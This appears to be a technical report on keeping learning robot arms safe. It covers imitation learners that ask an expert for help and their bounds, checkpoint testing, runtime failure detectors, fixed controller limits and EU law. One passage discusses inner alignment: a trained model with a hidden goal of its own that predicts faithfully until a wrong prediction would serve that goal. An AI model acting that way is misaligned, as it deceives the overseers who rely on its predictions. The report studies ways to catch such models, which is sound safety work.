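Let θ_t be the probability of a query at step t, |A| the number of possible actions, and w the starting weight of the true model. The theorem on queries states that

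E[θ₁³ + θ₂³ + θ₃³ + …] ≤ s, where s = |A| · (24/w + 12) / α³

The sum stays finite however long the robot works, so queries become rarer in the long run, but they may never stop. For example, if θ_t fell in proportion to 1/√t, the sum of the cubes would be finite, but the expected number of queries would still grow without limit.

The theorem on safety applies while the true model is among those the imitator keeps. The probability that it stays there at every step is at least 1 − α/w. Let p be the probability that some bad event happens within t steps if the expert acts throughout. The probability that it happens under the imitator, with the true model kept at every step, is at most

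t²s / [log z − 3 log log(1 + z^(1/3))]³, where z = t²s / (27p)

As p approaches zero, so does this bound, but very slowly.

Queries matter for this bound because they can make an action more likely than it would be under the expert. In the two-model example, if the model with 0.7 and 0.3 is the true one, the expert moves right with probability 0.3. The imitator moves right with probability 0.3 on its own and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 through a query, for a total of 0.36. In general, a query probability of θ can make an action up to 1 + θ times as likely as under the expert. These factors multiply over a run, so the robot must not ask too often if events are to unfold as they would under the expert.

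Both parts of that sum are zero for an action the expert would never take. Over its whole working life, the imitator therefore has at most an α/w chance of causing something that could never happen under the expert.

The results rest on these assumptions:

- **The true model is on the list.** One of the models must describe the expert exactly.
- **α is smaller than w.** Designers have to estimate w to choose α, and Cohen and colleagues can offer no general guidance on how.
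- **The situation is "fair".** The effect of an action, and the expert's behaviour, must not depend on whether the robot or the expert chose earlier actions. The safety theorem needs this condition, but the query theorem does not.
- **The expert chooses the action whenever the robot asks.** The set of possible actions must also be finite.

Fairness is hard to achieve on a robot because an operator who guides the arm by hand applies forces that the motors would not. A person called in suddenly may also act differently from one who has been steering all along.

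The theorems hold even if the expert's behaviour varies at random and changes over time, as long as a model on the list describes the change. They don't require the environment to be restarted or the imitator to learn how the environment works.

However, the constants are very large. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.001, s is about 4.8 trillion. The theorem allows a query at every step for 4.8 trillion decisions, which would take about 5,100 years at 30 decisions a second. The imitator also has up to a 10% chance of dropping the true model at some point. Dividing α by ten reduces that limit to 1% but makes s a thousand times larger.

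The safety bound is just as loose for events that are rare but possible. With the same values and only 1,000 decisions, it falls below 1 only if the event's probability under the expert is less than about one in 10^730,000. The travel agency results were far better than the bounds guarantee. The imitator asked for help only a few hundred times, although s is about 2 × 10^50 if all its models start with equal weights. Cohen and colleagues do not know whether a better proof could bring the bounds closer to these results.

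### Counting the chance of surviving every round

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines the payoff in each round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round if none has happened before. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round.

If a payoff is the chance of surviving one round, an average payoff of 0.999 gives only about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of surviving 1,000 rounds. Raising that chance to 99% takes a payoff of about 0.99999 in each round. Ordinary online learning only requires the average loss per round to approach zero, while Plaut and colleagues require the total risk added relative to the expert to approach zero.

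The learner never observes these payoffs, because a robot that finishes a movement safely gets no signal of how close it came to disaster. It learns only from the answers of an expert, called the mentor, who follows a fixed policy that need not be perfect.

To reuse a mentor's answer in a new state, the learner needs an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation. Under this assumption, if the learner is in state x and takes the mentor's action for state x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs by at most L times the distance between the two states from what it would be with the mentor's action for x. If L is 0.01 per millimetre, copying an answer from a plug position 2 mm away adds at most two percentage points to the risk of catastrophe.

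Even with this assumption, asking only occasionally can be disastrous. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help falls to zero, then in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe over a long enough period, even when the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible states into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and an answer in one section gives no information about the others.

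Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the learner asks for help 1,000 times in a million rounds. At least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, so the learner has to guess in them. If L = 1 and the states range from 0 to 1, each wrong guess adds at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe. But the learner makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

### When the robot can learn to act alone

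The result is much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the standard sense. Plaut and colleagues give two conditions, either of which is enough for choices between two actions:

- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes that the worst possible series of states can force on the best possible learner.
- The class has a finite VC dimension, a weaker measure of its complexity, and the next state is always sufficiently unpredictable. No set of states may be more than 1/σ times as likely as under some fixed reference distribution.

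Simple rules of the form "move left if the plug is beyond a certain point" have a VC dimension of only 1, but their Littlestone dimension is infinite because an adversary can keep choosing positions closer and closer to the unknown point.

The 2025 version of their algorithm combines random labelling with a gate:

1. At random moments, the robot asks the expert and uses the answers to train a default policy.
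2. In each new state, the default policy proposes an action.
3. The software finds the nearest stored state in which the expert chose that same action.
4. If this state is further away than a threshold ε, the robot asks, does what the expert chooses and stores the answer. Otherwise it carries out the proposal.

Random labels limit how often the default policy is wrong, and the gate limits the risk of each mistake to Lε. The total extra risk is at most the product of the two. The table shows a case in which one number describes the state, the Littlestone dimension is 1 and L is 1:

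| Decisions planned | Share asked at random | Expected mistakes, at most | Extra risk per mistake, at most | Total extra risk, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1% | 100 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1 trillion | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

A robot designed to make more decisions makes more mistakes, but they are much less dangerous because it uses a stricter threshold from the start. Its total risk is therefore lower than that of a robot designed to work for less time, though the risk does not fall as the robot works.

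The 2025 work extends this from avoiding catastrophe to doing a useful task where changes can be irreversible, there are no restarts and there are infinitely many possible states. Local generalisation must now also apply to the next state. If the robot uses the expert's action from a nearby state instead of the expert's action for its current state, the probabilities of the possible next states may differ by at most L times the distance between the two states.

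Under this assumption, Plaut and colleagues show that the reward lost over T steps is at most T + 1 times the total extra risk in the earlier problem. That risk approaches zero as the planned period gets longer, so the average loss per step does too. The share of decisions that need the expert also approaches zero. They say this is the first such guarantee for an infinite state space.

The guarantee becomes weak when many numbers are needed to describe a state. With n numbers, the algorithm asks at random in a share T^(−1/(2n+2)) of T decisions. For a billion decisions, or a little over a year at 30 a second, the shares are:

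| Numbers needed to describe the state | Share of decisions asked at random |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 3.2% |
| 7 | 27% |
| 100 | 90% |

Seven numbers can describe the joint angles of a typical robot arm, but not the camera images as well. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that an initial set of demonstrations could greatly reduce the number of queries.

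The assumption that states are unpredictable also fits a robot poorly, because a thirtieth of a second after one camera image, the arm can be in only a tiny part of its workspace. This makes σ very small and the bound very loose. The condition based on Littlestone dimension does not require unpredictable states, but it excludes even the simple rule about the plug's position.

### Must the expert be one of the models?

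Cohen and colleagues' theorems assume that one of the learner's models describes the human operator exactly, and the most basic objection is that no list of models will include such a description. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and hope that a close approximation would still keep bad events unlikely, but they have not proved it. Plaut and colleagues also assume that the expert's policy belongs to the class the learner considers.

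Cohen presented the imitator to AI safety researchers in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). The inner alignment problem is that training may select a model with its own goal, which predicts well until a wrong prediction would serve that goal. Cohen argues that the true model's prediction would differ at that moment, so the robot would ask for help. The same reasoning applies to models that are wrong but have no goal of their own.

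A thought experiment by the commenter Koen Holtman shows how much this depends on α. Suppose that ten billion models have equal weights and have all predicted the expert correctly so far. Then every model except the true one predicts the same fatal action. With α = 0.0001, the imitator keeps only 10,000 models, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that the true one is among them, so it would almost certainly take the fatal action without asking. With α at one in ten billion, it keeps every model and asks the expert, but s becomes 10^18 times larger.

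Local generalisation has a similar weakness. With a tight socket, a tiny change in position can decide the outcome, so L may be very large. Plaut and colleagues respond that the distance need not be physical. Two X-rays showing spots of 3.0 and 3.1 mm could count as very different if the risk of cancer rose sharply at 3 mm. The robot then needs a measure of distance that reflects danger, and Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm requires a perfect one. They compare this requirement to the unsolved problem of reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs.

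Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If every departure from the expert's action could be fatal, the learner would have to avoid every mistake, and Plaut and colleagues proved that this is impossible even for some simple policy classes when states are unpredictable.

### How many questions at the start?

Paul Christiano, commenting on Cohen's post, raised the problem that the robot may need many queries early on. Suppose it has 1,000 models of an operator, and each of the 999 wrong ones makes a mistake on a different type of socket. Whenever a new type appears, one model's prediction differs from the rest. The robot can't tell in advance whether that model is the wrong one, so it has to ask, and each answer eliminates only one model. It may need 999 queries. If each answer eliminated half of the remaining models, ten queries would be enough.

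Cohen agreed that the number of queries can grow in proportion to 1/w, and added that the proven bound is worse. But Cohen thought the example was unrealistic, because most wrong models would make mistakes early and often, so each answer would rule out many of them. Christiano replied that a theorem should then state this as an assumption and show how much it helps.

Ordinary demonstrations before deployment could produce the same effect. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that these demonstrations raise the true model's weight exponentially if a large share of the other models soon prove wrong. The demonstrations help much less if the models differ only in situations they don't cover. In the plug example, a thousand demonstrations with one type of socket would not show what the operator does with another.

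Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, proposed that the robot ask less often by ignoring a limited amount of disagreement. Suppose that dangerous models have a combined starting weight of at most ε, and the true model has a weight of at least δ. With two possible actions and an expert who never acts at random, the robot acts alone if the weight behind one action exceeds the weight behind the other by more than ε, or if no remaining model supports the other action. Otherwise, it asks.

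The number of queries is then roughly log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001 this is about 17, compared with 1,000 if the number were 1/δ. Christiano accepted this solution for experts whose actions are not random, but thought that ε/δ could be 2^100 or more for the very large models that concern AI safety researchers. Nobody knows how to measure ε or δ for a robot policy.

### Can a robot compute this?

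Exact computation is possible only for small examples, because the imitator has to keep a weight for every model and look up each kept model's prediction at every step. In the travel agency example, half a million models were manageable because the 12 preferences could be handled separately. Even the small add-on network of Xu and colleagues has far too many possible settings for exact computation. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) themselves describe the 2022 imitator as intractable in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*.

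Plaut and colleagues' algorithm also goes through a long list of policies at every update. It can replace an infinite policy class with a finite approximation, but the approximation's size grows exponentially with the VC dimension.

Engineers could approximate the imitator with several neural networks, but Evan Hubinger, who introduced the term "inner alignment", doubted in the comments that this would preserve the guarantee. He pointed out that ordinary training finds one model that fits the data and does not keep track of all the plausible ones. Networks trained in the same way also tend to behave alike, so they may all make the same mistake. Kosoy suggested increasing variety with random starting points, added noise or an evolving population of networks, but acknowledged that these heuristics would have no formal guarantees. Cohen told another commenter that the result solves the problem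 only for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

### Is it safe to wait for an answer?

Both methods assume that the expert's answer arrives before the next action. If an arm receives 30 commands a second, the expert has 33 milliseconds to answer, which is too short for a person to understand the situation and respond. Even if the robot asks with a probability of 1% at each step, it has a 26% chance of asking at least once in any second. These scattered requests would also create the sudden switches of control that people handle poorly.

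Designers could let the robot choose one second-long movement instead of 30 separate commands. The expert would have more time to answer, and the robot would have fewer moments at which it might ask. But if each command has 20 options, there are 20^30 possible movements, and the bound on the imitator's queries grows in proportion to the number of options. A trusted program could instead answer within the control cycle, but the guarantee would then compare the robot with that program rather than with a person.

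Stopping until help arrives works only if stopping is safe. A robot arm in open air can usually hold its position, but one pressing a plug into a socket may do further damage if it keeps applying the same force while it waits. A hovering drone uses up its battery, and a car that stops on a motorway becomes an obstacle. The theorems do not cover the time spent waiting, because they treat a query and its answer as a single step.

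Kosoy's proposal explicitly assumes that asking instead of acting is never unsafe, an assumption Kosoy says people should question. Christiano raised the possibility that many systems might stop at once. This could happen in a fleet if, for example, a new batch of sockets looks unfamiliar to all 16 robots and only one operator is on duty.

Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, considers robots and other learners that have no expert to ask but can decline to act when an input looks unfamiliar. This can keep the average loss low if the inputs come from a fixed distribution, but the bounds worsen exponentially with the number of dimensions. If every input is far from anything familiar, the learner has no safe way to explore. Declining to act must also be safe, so this does not help a robot with no safe place to stop.

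### What would a practical version keep?

The simplest approximation uses several networks and takes the lowest probability that any of them gives to each action. Suppose four networks give "push harder" a probability of 0.99 and "back off" 0.01, while a fifth gives the reverse. The average probability of pushing harder is 0.79, but under the conservative rule the robot takes each action with a probability of only 0.01 and asks the expert the other 98% of the time.

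This version keeps one part of the theorem exactly. If at least one network gives the expert's true probabilities in the current state, the robot is never more likely to take an action without asking than the expert is to take it. This holds even if most of the other networks disagree with the correct one. But if all five networks are wrong in the same way, the robot acts without asking, as it would under a gate based on their disagreement.

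The approximation loses the bound of α/w, because that bound depends on the weight of the true model and a handful of networks has no comparable number. Adding networks makes the robot more cautious, but doesn't protect against a mistake they all share. Queries are also not guaranteed to become rarer, because retraining keeps changing the networks and they may go on disagreeing.

The original imitator's weights reflect every answer the expert has given, and a model that looks implausible can come back into consideration. A practical system should therefore keep all query answers and use them in later training.

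Continuous actions need a further change, because small differences can trigger needless queries. Suppose two networks each predict a range of sideways movements with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm, centred 2 mm apart. The ranges overlap so little that the robot would ask for help about 95% of the time. If the centres were only 0.5 mm apart, it would still ask 38% of the time. Asking is sensible if a 2 mm difference can jam the plug, but wasteful in open air, where either movement would work. Designers could group actions that have the same practical effect, but a wrong grouping could hide the difference between a safe movement and a dangerous one.

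## How can a bad update be caught before it does damage?

A team can catch many bad updates by testing each new checkpoint before a robot uses it, but tests small enough to be practical miss small losses of skill and rare failures, so the robot also needs safeguards that work while it runs. Suppose the operators of the plug-inserting arm spend a day correcting it because it jams one type of socket, and retrain it that night. The new checkpoint may be better or worse than yesterday's. Gao and colleagues distinguish three steps, in which engineers validate the new weights, release them, and only then activate them on a robot. The team can stop a bad update at any of these steps, and it can limit the damage earlier, during training.

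### Limiting what an update can change

If the team freezes the existing policy and trains only a small correcting network, as in the book-flipping experiment, the old behaviour returns as soon as someone switches the correction off. The team can also cap the correction. For example, if the network can shift the gripper position planned by the base policy by at most 2 mm, even a badly trained network can't move the commanded position further than that.

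But the plan itself can move, because the base policy makes a new one every second from wherever the gripper is. If the add-on pushes 2 mm to the left each time and the base policy doesn't steer back, the gripper is 1 cm off after five seconds. A cap therefore limits sudden errors better than slow drift. Freezing the base policy doesn't rule out failure either, as the book-flipping add-on showed.

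A tight cap also limits what an update can repair. If the operator must move a jammed plug 5 mm to free it, an add-on capped at 2 mm cannot learn to make that movement in one step.

### Testing the new checkpoint

The release test should cover both the jamming that the team tried to fix and the sockets that the arm already handled well, because retraining can worsen skills that nobody corrected. Comparing the old and new versions is fairer if both run from the same starting positions.

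The test that needs the fewest resources uses recorded data instead of a robot, but its results can be misleading. Allshire and colleagues compared several measures of this kind with real-world performance. Policies with a lower training loss, or with smaller errors when predicting the actions in held-out demonstrations, tended to do better on the robot. The loss on held-out demonstrations, a standard measure in machine learning, had no significant correlation with real-world performance. For one large policy, this loss started to rise while performance on the robot was still improving. Allshire and colleagues find these measures helpful for small design decisions, but say the measures cannot reliably predict success rates or reveal how a policy fails.

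So the robot has to attempt the task. Suppose the new checkpoint completes 18 of 20 test insertions. Its measured success rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The range narrows slowly with more trials:

| Test result | 95% range for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 68% to 99% |
| 45 of 50 | 78% to 97% |
| 180 of 200 | 85% to 94% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88% to 92% |

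These ranges assume that the trials are independent and resemble the robot's real work.

Small tests often miss a decline in a skill. Suppose an update reduces the arm's success rate at inserting an older type of plug from 95% to 85%. If the team releases any checkpoint that succeeds in at least 18 of 20 trials, this one has a 40% chance of passing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 80%, the team would need about 200 trials of each version.

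A drop in measured success after an update is hard to interpret. In Li and colleagues' real-robot experiments, success fell after five of the 24 updates across three methods and four tasks, by up to 15 percentage points. Each checkpoint had only 20 trials, so 15 points is a difference of three trials, and the results cannot show which of those updates did real damage.

Choosing the best of many checkpoints by test score adds another error. If ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 80% and each is tested in 20 trials, the highest score will average about 93%, purely by luck. DAgger's last step selects a policy this way, so the team should test the selected policy again in fresh trials before trusting its score.

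Testing many old skills makes it more likely that a harmless update will be rejected. If 20 independent tests each wrongly fail a harmless update 5% of the time, the update has a 64% chance of failing at least one. The team can repeat a failed test with more trials, provided it sets the rule for doing so in advance.

Detecting rare failures takes even more trials. If a policy fails 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299. A team therefore needs about 300 trials without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. If one trial fails, the team needs 473 in total. Even a policy that fails in only 0.5% of trials has just a 22% chance of getting through 299 without a failure.

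An arm that inserts 800 plugs in an eight-hour shift could complete 300 trials in three hours overnight. An in-session system does not have time to run that many trials between updates. At the pace of Gu and colleagues' bit-insertion session, 299 trials would take about 2.6 hours of robot motion, far longer than each checkpoint stayed in use.

### What can simulation add?

A simulator can run thousands of trials without breaking any sockets, including trials that would be too dangerous in reality, such as those where a hand reaches into the arm's path. The results are useful only if they predict what the real robot will do.

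Allshire and colleagues compared simulated and real results for 12 checkpoints, four from each of three groups that differed in network design or training data. The tasks were throwing bottles into a bin, loading a dish rack and turning mugs the right way up, with 50 trials per task. After averaging each checkpoint's results over the three tasks, they found a correlation of 0.85 for complete success and 0.91 for task progress, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. With only 12 checkpoints, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.96 for complete success and from 0.70 to 0.97 for task progress.

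With a correlation of 0.85, if the checkpoints' real success rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, predictions from the simulator will typically be off by about 5 points. That is accurate enough to reject a checkpoint that has collapsed, but often not to choose between yesterday's policy and today's. The 12 checkpoints probably also differed from each other more than a policy changes from one night to the next, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Averaging over three tasks can hide a loss on one of them, and none of the three involves a fit as tight as a plug in a socket.

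Even a perfect correlation between simulated and real results would not make the failure rates equal. If a checkpoint completes 3,000 simulated insertions without a failure, its failure rate in the simulator is probably below 0.1%. On the real arm it could be much higher, for instance if the simulated sockets are smoother than the real ones. Simulation is therefore best used as a first filter, so that the team can reserve its robot trials for checkpoints that have a chance of passing.

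### Releasing the update to one robot first

Before the new checkpoint controls anything, it can plan in the background while the old one drives the arm. This shows where their planned actions differ without letting the new checkpoint damage anything. However, the old version's actions still determine which states arise, so this test cannot reveal how the new version's errors would compound.

The next step is to let the updated policy control a single robot. Suppose 16 arms share a policy and each inserts 800 plugs a day. The current version breaks one socket in 1,000, and the new one would break one in 200. If all the arms switch at once, they will break about 64 sockets on the first day. If only one switches, it will break about four, and the other 15, still running the current version, will break about 12 in total.

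The team should decide beforehand what result will stop the release. A rule of reverting to the old version if the pilot arm breaks three or more sockets in a day has a 76% chance of catching this update on the first day. It would wrongly reject an update that is no worse than the old version about 5% of the time. Setting the limit at five or more broken sockets over two days would catch the bad update 90% of the time, with about a 2% chance of a wrong rejection. The team should also compare the pilot arm with the other 15. If a weak batch of sockets arrives, breakages will rise on all of them, and the team will know not to blame the update.

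The test is fair only if the pilot arm does ordinary work. The test will also miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 insertions would appear on average after 125 days with one arm, but after only about eight days with all 16, so it will probably first appear after the full release. Wang and colleagues' fleet experiment did not compare a staged release with a full one.

### Going back to the old version

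Restoring an old checkpoint is quick only if the team has saved everything it depends on. Changes in image resizing or action scaling can harm a policy even if its weights stay the same, so the saved version should include the image processing, the action scale and the thresholds of any failure detector, as well as the weights. It also makes sense to restore the old version between episodes, which is when TIDE installs new ones. If the arm is already in a dangerous state, someone has to stop it before the old version is restored.

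Restoring the previous version does not repair the sockets that the new version broke, and the faulty version's recordings remain in the dataset. If the next update is trained on them as examples of good work, the fault can return. The team can avoid this by recording which version produced each episode, then excluding the faulty version's actions while keeping the operator's corrections.

The old policy may also be out of date. If the factory changed to a new type of plug on the day of the update, it may be no safer than the faulty policy, and the arm should stop until the team has a version that works.

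### Detecting failures while the robot runs

A runtime failure detector monitors the robot and raises an alarm when a run seems to be going wrong. Some of the gates that request labels can also do this, but for safety the most important measures are how many failures the detector misses and how soon it reacts.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, developed FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful runs. The team therefore doesn't have to collect examples of every way in which the robot can fail. The version that worked most consistently does the following:

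1. A network learns to turn the observations from successful demonstrations into random noise with a standard spread.
2. While the robot works, the network transforms each new observation in the same way. Unfamiliar observations tend to give unusually large values, and their size is the score.
3. A further set of successful runs shows how high the score normally goes at each point in the task. The software sets the alarm limit a little above that.

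The limit is set so that at most 5% of successful runs cause an alarm, provided they take place under the same conditions as the runs used to set it. This guarantee does not cover failed runs, so the detector could miss any number of them. It also requires at least 19 successful runs to set the width of the margin. Some of the real-robot tests used only 12, which is enough to guarantee that at most about 8% of successful runs cause an alarm.

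Xu and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failed runs that cause an alarm and the share of successful runs that don't. Guessing gives 50%. The best results averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots that folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. These averages use whichever of several scoring methods did best in each setting, so a team that has to pick one method in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

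When conditions changed but the alarm limits did not, most scoring methods raised false alarms more often, at times on nearly every successful run. In some tests the towel started out crumpled next to an unfamiliar spatula, and in others it was green when all the training towels had been white or grey. Many of the successful runs in these tests were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable. Setting new limits from successful runs in the changed conditions helped, but a robot that has just encountered something new has no such runs yet.

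Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *ARMADA*, compare the whole run so far with the original demonstrations. Their detector describes each moment by features from the policy's own image-processing network. It then looks for the demonstration whose sequence of moments matches the run most closely, and raises an alarm if even that one is too different. They report an average balanced accuracy of nearly 95% on four real tasks, and give separate detection and false-alarm rates for two of them:

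| Task | Failed runs that caused an alarm | Successful runs that caused an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Hanging a mug on a holder | 78.0% | 17.5% |
| Pouring marbles into a bowl | 97.8% | 8.7% |

The mug figures give a balanced accuracy of only 80%. An overall average near 95% would therefore need almost perfect detection on the other two tasks, unless the figures come from different trials.

As a policy improves, a larger share of the alarms are false. Suppose the plug-inserting arm fails in 50 of 1,000 runs. At the rates for the mug task, the detector would catch 39 of those failures and raise 167 false alarms, so about four alarms in five would be false. At the rates for the marble task, it would catch 49 and raise 83 false alarms. An operator who keeps finding nothing wrong may stop taking the alarms seriously.

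Alarms can also come late or be false. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the detector reacted to an early failure after a noticeable delay. In another, it raised an alarm because the robot was slow to grasp a mug, but the robot then hung the mug up successfully. After an alarm, their system moves the robot back to an earlier position while a person restores the scene, which is possible if a mug has fallen over but not if it has broken.

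Detectors like these can also go out of date with each update. If retraining changes the policy's image features, the same scene gets a different score and the old threshold is no longer calibrated. A version that inserts plugs faster may trigger false alarms because its successful runs look unfamiliar. Setting a new threshold can instead lead to missed failures. If the operators count crooked insertions as successes, the detector will treat them as normal.

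Recalibration also takes time. Yu and colleagues ran 30 episodes to set the threshold at every stage. Li and colleagues found calibration highly unstable with 20 episodes. For this reason, they left out three methods, including the main score from FAIL-Detect, when they compared detectors on a real robot. In Yu and colleagues' tests, that score flagged most successful runs. They suspect that their robot's more varied starting positions caused this. A team should therefore measure a detector's error rates on its own robot rather than rely on published ones.

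Li and colleagues' own gate, which tracks task progress, avoids this recalibration. In simulation, its best balanced accuracy was at least 96% on each of four tasks. However, it is slow. With fixed settings, on two tasks that were not used to choose them, it flagged failed runs after an average of 35% and 41% of the maximum episode length. Some of that time passed before anything went wrong, but a gate that triggers only when progress stalls or reverses cannot prevent the first hard impact.

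### Limits that the policy cannot change

A separate controller can limit the arm's force, speed and workspace regardless of what the policy has learned. It checks every command from the policy and, if a command would exceed a limit, reduces it or stops the arm. The software that installs new checkpoints should not have permission to change these limits.

The limits have to allow for the distance the arm travels before it stops:

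d = v · t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the controller's reaction time and a the braking deceleration. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², an arm moving at 1 m/s needs 20 cm to stop. At 0.25 m/s it needs about 3 cm. The faster arm's boundary must therefore lie at least 20 cm away from anything it must not hit.

Updating the policy does not make these limits less accurate, because they don't depend on it. But they only prevent harm that shows up in the force, speed or position of the arm. If it takes 15 N to insert a plug fully, and a misaligned plug cracks its socket at 12 N, no force limit can allow the insertion and also prevent the crack. A robot can also pour water over a circuit board while staying within its force, speed and position limits.

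An update can also change what the robot does, so that the old limits are no longer strict enough. A speed that is safe while the gripper holds a plug could injure someone if the new policy picks up a knife.

When the controller reduces a command to stay within the limits, the recording should include the motion the arm actually made. Otherwise, training will pair the camera images with a movement that never happened.

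### What EU law requires

The main EU law for a robot of this kind is the *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (Regulation 2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027. Under it, the manufacturer's risk assessment should cover software updates that are foreseeable when the machine goes on sale, and risks from intended changes in the machine's behaviour over its lifetime.

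The regulation's Annex III sets specific requirements for control systems with "self-evolving" behaviour:

- The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space.
- The system must record data on safety-related decisions.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it remains safe.

The annex also requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Even while the machine is learning, neither it nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard. A fixed controller that the learned policy cannot alter is a direct way to meet this requirement.

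An update needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a machine meets the rules, if it counts as a substantial change. A physical or digital change is substantial if it meets all three of these conditions: the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it calls for significant new protective measures. Whoever makes the change must carry out the new assessment. Nightly retraining on plugs, within limits the manufacturer has already assessed, would probably not be substantial. If the factory retrained the arm to handle blades and had to add a guard, the change probably would be substantial, and the factory would have to do the assessment.

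Some learning systems also need an assessment by an independent body. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists among these safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. The law firm Baker McKenzie also lists machines with such systems built in. A policy that only inserts plugs, while a conventional controller keeps people safe, would probably not need this assessment, but a learned failure detector that stops the arm to protect people could.

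It is disputed whether "self-evolving" includes a policy that stops learning before the machine goes on sale. The certification company Intertek (2025) argues that it does, because the behaviour evolved during training and appears during operation. On that reading, freezing the policy would not exempt the machine from the stricter rules.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals more directly with learning during operation. Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they go on sale to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and to mitigate any such feedback loops. One would arise if a robot trained on its own crooked insertions because nobody had corrected them. Under Article 43(4), changes to such a system and its performance do not count as a substantial modification if the provider had already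 determined them at the first conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation. A plan that only announces nightly retraining would probably be too vague. A stronger one would specify the training data, the release tests and the limits on what may change.

In July 2026, however, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved machinery to a different list of products under the AI Act. Products on that list are for most purposes not directly subject to the Act, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the published version of the same law. According to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary from a German occupational safety body, the amendment was proposed late and remained contentious for a long time.

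The European Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the part of the AI Act that contains Article 15(4), as well as the Act's rules on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. Article 43(4) is not on that list, so the test for machinery will probably still be whether the manufacturer foresaw and planned the change.

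The amendment also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component. An AI system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for automation or better performance do not count, which probably excludes many policies that just carry out a task. Medical devices, however, remain on the original list, so Article 15(4) will apply directly to a high-risk surgical robot from 2 August 2028.
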